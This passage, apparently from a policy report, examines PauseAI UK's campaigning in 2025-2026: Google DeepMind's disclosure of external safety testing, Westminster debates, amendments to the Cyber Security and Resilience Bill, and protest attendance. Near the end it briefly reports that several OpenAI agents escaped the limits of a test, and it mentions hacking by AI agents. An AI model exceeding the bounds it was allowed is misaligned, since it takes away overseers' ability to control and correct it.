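Google was willing to name testers elsewhere, so secrecy does not explain the omission very well. On 11 December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced an expanded partnership with AISI and listed the three groups it had named to TIME among the experts who had tested its models, "including Gemini 3". It still did not say what each group had done, or when.

OpenAI has disclosed more about its outside testing than Google has. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies, lists AISI, its American counterpart and a team at Microsoft among OpenAI's outside testers, along with the subjects they covered. It also gives the longest continuous access any of them had before deployment, which was between two and three weeks. OpenAI does not give exact dates either, so the letter's third demand was stricter than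 the practice of Google's main rival, but Google could have met most of it by disclosing what OpenAI did.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is much longer than the report for Gemini 3 Pro and gives more space to external testing. It has separate sections on independent tests of the model's potential for cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. It is unclear whether AISI had access to Argon, Carbon or Neon before their first users did.

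Google still has discretion over all this. According to its *Frontier safety* page, it will involve external parties "where required or appropriate", which is close to the wording that made commitment I hard to enforce. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the rules Google adopted in April 2026, calls them an improvement overall but concludes that they still rely on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

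### Did the letter cause the change?

In his review of the chapter's year, Miller writes that Google "notably" gave AISI pre-deployment access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after the letter. He does not say that the letter led to the access, but he lists it among the group's achievements, so readers will naturally make the connection. An automated summary posted under the review wrongly stated that Miller attributes the access at least partly to the letter.

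The stronger claim has some merit. The letter led to a news story that exposed a specific and embarrassing failure, and Google did not repeat it with its next flagship model. Giving AISI a model a few weeks earlier is also an easy way to avoid another bad headline.

But Google had other reasons to do the same thing. AISI had already been evaluating frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and Nolan and Kahn reported that Google had given it earlier generations of Gemini. Giving AISI late access to Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been a lapse in a hurried release, in which case Google might have gone back to its usual practice without any letter. The partnership that Google and AISI announced in December also suggests that the two were getting closer anyway.

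Google's reporting began to improve before the letter. Journalists and policy experts began criticising Google in April 2025, and it expanded its first model card within two weeks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, the day that model reached paying subscribers and four weeks before the letter. The June protest could have influenced this, but so could months of bad press.

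New rules are probably the best explanation for the better reports. The European Union's AI Act placed duties on the makers of the most powerful models from August 2025, the month of the letter. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, as the Institute for Law & AI explains. The code asks for independent external evaluation, and Google said in July 2025 that it would sign. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google refers to its "systemic risk assessment", and "systemic risk" is the AI Act's term. California passed a law in September 2025 that took effect the next January. It requires developers to publish a report by the time they deploy a new frontier model, and the largest developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. These requirements are close to what the letter's second and third demands sought, and they carry legal penalties.

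Politics in Washington may also have affected the Gemini 4 releases. Google's restricted launch of Argon came two days after President Trump gathered the heads of the AI industry to sign a joint safety agreement, according to the Hebrew article *Google unveils a new AI model but is in no hurry to release it to the public* (Ginzburg, 2026).

The strongest evidence against a large effect is that Google has moved least on what the letter requested. The letter asked for a definition, a timeline, and the names and dates of outside tests, not for AISI to have models before release. If it had strongly influenced Google, the company would probably have made some concession on those requests. It more likely had a small effect, by making it more embarrassing for Google to give AISI a model late again. Only people inside Google or AISI could confirm even that, and none of them seem to have spoken about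 it publicly.

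## What has PauseAI UK achieved in Parliament and on the street?

PauseAI UK has got its arguments into Parliament, sometimes word for word, but it has not changed the law. It helped bring about a debate on AI safety in December 2025, and two months later MPs considered its amendments to a cyber security bill, but the amendments failed without a vote. Its protests have grown from dozens of people to hundreds, although only about half the people at its big march in February 2026 were its own supporters.

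### A film and a debate

In October 2025, two months after the letter to Hassabis, the group screened a documentary in the Houses of Parliament. Michaël Trazzi's film is about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Miller spoke beforehand about the lobbying against the bill, according to PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*. The British government had promised its own AI bill but kept delaying it, and Miller writes that the film helped show MPs and peers what such a bill could contain and how hard big technology companies might fight it. Neither he nor PauseAI says how many politicians came.

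The debate took place on 10 December in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber for MPs. A Westminster Hall debate lets MPs raise a subject and obliges a minister to answer in public. MPs cannot vote on the topic, and the debate cannot change the law or commit the government to anything. At the end of this one, the MPs agreed that they had "considered AI safety".

Miller writes that PauseAI UK proposed the debate, helped organise it, sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches. The official record in Hansard, republished by Parallel Parliament (2025), supports much of this. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the debate, thanked Miller and Jonathan Bostock of PauseAI for their help and encouraged all MPs to read PauseAI's briefing. He also complained that a sandwich has more regulation than AI companies, which was the slogan of the June protest. Nobody has said which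 speeches the group drafted.

Twenty MPs spoke, not counting the chair. Miller writes that "several" of them had signed the letter to Hassabis, but Hansard records only two signatories speaking, Mohamed and Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru.

Lake came closest to the campaign's main demand. He wanted a global ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until scientists broadly agreed it was safe, and asked the government to bring the United States and China together to discuss it. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, asked for a law requiring advance evaluations of frontier models. She also doubted the government's view that AI companies were keeping to international agreements, a broader version of the letter's complaint.

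Most of the others had different worries, such as chatbots that give mental health advice, deepfakes, scams and the pirating of novels to train AI. Mark Sewards described an AI replica of himself that he had built for constituents and then shut down because it made more work for him. Shockat Adam told the story of SB 1047 much as PauseAI had. However, he said the question was "not whether to halt its progression" but how to make AI safe. Mohamed himself asked for an AI bill and perhaps a new select committee, but not for a pause.

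Ben Spencer, speaking for the Conservatives, said it was naive at best to expect hostile states to observe international protocols on AI. This is a serious objection to a pause, and nobody addressed it in the time left.

The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government preferred to regulate most AI at the point of use, through existing rules such as those on data protection and discrimination. He praised AISI, which had tested more than 30 models, and declined to predict whether or when an AI bill would come. He answered Lake by listing Britain's discussions at the G7, the OECD and the UN, but did not say what he thought of a prohibition.

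### The cyber security amendments

The group next tried to influence a bill that could actually become law. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the rules on how providers of essential services, such as energy and water companies, protect their computer systems and report incidents to regulators. In written evidence to MPs in January, PauseAI UK (2026) argued that the bill measured incidents only by their scale, such as how many people they affected and for how long. If an AI system failed in a strange new way without doing much damage, nobody would have to report it, and the same fault could turn up somewhere more dangerous.

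The group proposed three changes to deal with this:

- A new kind of failure involving machine learning would count towards making an incident reportable, even if someone had prevented the damage.
- The report would explain what part the AI system played.
- The national team that handles cyber incidents would pass the technical details to AISI within 72 hours.

Miller has since described the plan as a way to tell AISI about cyberattacks that use AI in novel ways, but the text also covers an AI system that goes wrong without any attacker.

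Mohamed put forward amendments in almost exactly the group's words, and a committee of MPs debated them on 5 February 2026. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) records that Spencer introduced the amendments without having discussed them with Mohamed, and had to work out their purpose himself. He thought they were mainly meant to collect data on hackers' use of AI. Narayan said he shared Spencer's position of "understanding but not supporting them". He argued that the bill did not single out any other source of risk and that naming AI would give it undue priority. Spencer then withdrew the amendment.

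The following month an MP asked the government in writing whether the bill would capture "novel failure modes" in machine learning systems, a phrase very close to PauseAI UK's. Narayan answered that companies would have to report any incident that met the threshold, whatever its cause (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He did not address the group's objection that the threshold would let small but revealing failures go unreported, and he did not mention AISI.

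The government still had a reasonable case, because a water company can't easily tell whether a failure is new to its whole industry. PauseAI UK recognised this and suggested that regulators keep a register of known failures and that companies report whenever they were in doubt. That could produce many unimportant reports. The proposal to share information with AISI is easier to defend, because it would use reports that companies had already made.

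In his June review of the year, Miller wrote that the group was working on amendments and contacting MPs and peers who might introduce them. He did not mention that MPs had already considered one set of amendments and dropped it. The bill then went to the House of Lords. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which runs to 21 August, has nothing like PauseAI UK's wording under the clauses that Mohamed had tried to amend. Baroness Neville-Jones proposed two changes to the reporting clause, both of which would have made fewer incidents count.

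PauseAI UK also made a proposal that it told MPs was its most important, that operators of essential services should be able to switch off any AI system they depend on and keep a basic service running without it. Otherwise, it argued, an operator who noticed an AI system behaving strangely would be tempted to leave it on. It gave the example of CrowdStrike's faulty software update of July 2024, which did not involve AI but crashed about 8.5 million computers and disrupted hospitals and airlines. This seems to me the group's best idea on the bill, but the amendments MPs debated in February did not include it.

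### Other groups' campaigns

ControlAI, a separate campaign group, made a better-known "kill switch" proposal. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes its work with the Labour MP Alex Sobel on a clause that would let ministers order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. PauseAI UK wanted instead to put a duty on the companies that use AI. ControlAI's clause was among those before MPs on 16 June, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron later proposed a revised version in the Lords, which suggests that the Commons had not accepted the original.

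Kidron, who had signed the letter to Hassabis, also proposed requiring AISI's approval before companies could offer certain AI services in Britain. This would go much further than the letter, which asked Google to be more open about its releases and safety tests but not to get approval. In her explanatory note, she links the proposal to an international call for "red lines" on AI and does not mention PauseAI UK.

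In September more than 70 MPs and peers urged Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, to support restrictions on superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026). It is unclear who organised the appeal, though the kill switch in the headline suggests ControlAI. PauseAI UK had gathered a similar number of names a year earlier, but that is not a good reason to credit it with this appeal.

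PauseAI UK launched its own campaign for an AI Liability Bill shortly before Miller's review in June 2026. Miller called the bill the most useful law that Britain could realistically pass in the short term, and said the group was assembling a coalition to support it. No bill seems to have followed, and it is unclear which organisations joined the coalition. Peers proposed personal penalties for senior executives in the cyber security bill, but these were for cases where companies neglect their duties under that bill, not when a developer's AI causes harm.

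### The march of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and several other groups marched through King's Cross, past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. They demanded that the chief executives of leading AI companies publicly support a pause. The campaign had put Hassabis's company on mock trial eight months earlier. In its press release, PauseAI (2026) said that he had already stated that he would support a pause in principle, and it called on the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to do the same.

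PauseAI did not quote Hassabis or give his conditions, so it is hard to know how much he had conceded. Supporting a pause in principle commits a chief executive to little if the pause depends on every competitor stopping too. But PauseAI UK also wants everyone to stop together, so his position may be closer to the group's than it sounds.

The main partner was Pull the Plug. Harry Atkinson, who used to work in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set it up in late 2025. The group campaigns on the harm AI does now and wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. People worried about present harms and people worried about extinction have often seen each other as a distraction. Miller called the march a great success in bringing them together.

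The marchers had varied concerns about AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that many talked about data centres and water, and that a picture-book author had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". Maxime Fournes of PauseAI Global told the crowd that they did not agree on everything but had all concluded that AI should slow down. One marcher, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, described mixed feelings about the event in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) and called the concern about water "dumb".

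PauseAI counted more than 300 marchers. Transformer estimated 300 at the peak, and Pull the Plug claimed 500 for the whole day, including a discussion meeting afterwards. These figures are compatible, since people come and go. Miller wrote that PauseAI and Pull the Plug had equal numbers there, which would mean PauseAI brought about 150 people. The march is therefore good evidence that a few hundred Londoners would protest against AI companies, but weaker evidence of how many wanted a pause.

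### The surge in September

Support jumped again in September 2026, with the news about hacking by AI agents and the 10% extinction warning. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). Foot gave the deadline as the end of this decade, which is much sooner.

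Foot gave no source for his figure of tens of thousands of sign-ups and did not say what signing up involved. Miller told him that after three years of fairly steady growth, everything had "completely changed" in a week.

PauseAI UK protested at the gates of Downing Street in mid-September to deliver the warning. Foot, who quoted Miller at the protest, dated it to Tuesday 15 September, while IBTimes UK dated it to Wednesday 16 September. Neither gave the size of the crowd.

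On 21 November PauseAI held what it called its largest rally yet, with around 1,000 people demanding a moratorium on advanced AI. The only report of it seems to be a short passage in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). Mills doesn't say where the rally took place or which chapter organised it. London is a reasonable guess, because Mills mentions the rally while reporting on a London march, and in June Miller had announced plans for a London conference within six months, with a protest alongside it at least twice the size of February's. But another national chapter could have held it.

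Mills was writing about a march on 5 December, when hundreds of people walked from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug organised it. It was called the March Against the Machines, a name PauseAI had used on the sign-up page for the joint march in February. This time, Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* listed surveillance, copyright, misinformation and the environment among its reasons to march, and did not mention extinction or a pause.

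### Does attendance double every seven months?

Miller wrote in June 2026 that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests had doubled about every seven months, and called the trend "(very) roughly exponential". The published figures allow a rough check. Between the protest at Google DeepMind in June 2025 and the march in February 2026, the crowd grew from about 60 to about 300. That is a fivefold increase, or 2.3 doublings, in eight months, so it doubled about every 3.4 months. Other choices give other answers:

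| First crowd | Later crowd | Months between | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (May 2023) | 300 (February 2026) | 33 | 4.6 |
| 20 (February 2025) | 300 (February 2026) | 13 | 3.2 |
| 60 (June 2025) | 500 (February 2026, whole day) | 8 | 2.6 |
| 60 (June 2025) | 300 (February 2026, peak) | 8 | 3.4 |
| 60 (June 2025) | 150 (February 2026, PauseAI's half) | 8 | 6.0 |
| 300 (February 2026) | 1,000 (November 2026, if in London) | 9 | 5.0 |

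All of these are faster than seven months, so Miller's figure looks cautious. The fairest comparison probably leaves out Pull the Plug's supporters, and it comes closest to his estimate. But many of the 60 people in June 2025 were probably in London for PauseAI's conference, and without them the starting figure would be lower and the growth faster.

The claim's weakness is that it rests on a few protests, most of them the largest of their time. Miller said in February 2026 that every protest was bigger than the last, but the crowd of 20 a year earlier was, by his own account, an anomaly. The figures also fit either steady growth or a few sudden jumps. If crowds doubled every seven months, 300 people in February would have become about 710 by 21 November. If the rally was PauseAI UK's, its turnout exceeded that trend, but the frightening news in September could easily account for the difference.

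The rally also suggests that few of the new supporters had become active. If tens of thousands of people signed up in September, 1,000 is at most 5% of them.

### Where the government stands

As of early December 2026, the government does not seem to have introduced an AI bill or even started a consultation on one. Labour had promised "binding regulation" of the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto. Days before the Westminster Hall debate, Liz Kendall told a committee of MPs that she would legislate where she saw a need but did not commit to an AI bill.

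The policy has since stayed much as Narayan described it in that debate. According to Westminster Brief, he told MPs in May 2026 that the government was relying on AISI, on a growing industry of private firms that check AI systems, and on regulation at the point of use. The next month, in a debate also published by Westminster Brief, a peer complained that ministers were passing a law on cyber security but had "hesitated" to do the same for AI safety.

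The House of Lords Library notes that both this government and the last have acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI, which is the campaigners' main fear, and have supported work to reduce it. The subject has moved up the agenda since the summer. Narayan now attends Cabinet as minister for AI. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the House of Commons science committee asked him for an update after several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test.

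On 15 September Louise Haigh, Burnham's deputy, told the annual Trades Union Congress that the government needed to "heed the warnings" of the people developing AI and was ready to work with other countries on public safety. Her remarks were warmer than anything Narayan had said the previous December, and PauseAI UK wants Britain to lead international cooperation. But Haigh was responding to the same alarming news that had led many people to sign up with the group, and Foot's report of the speech doesn't mention a pause or a new law.
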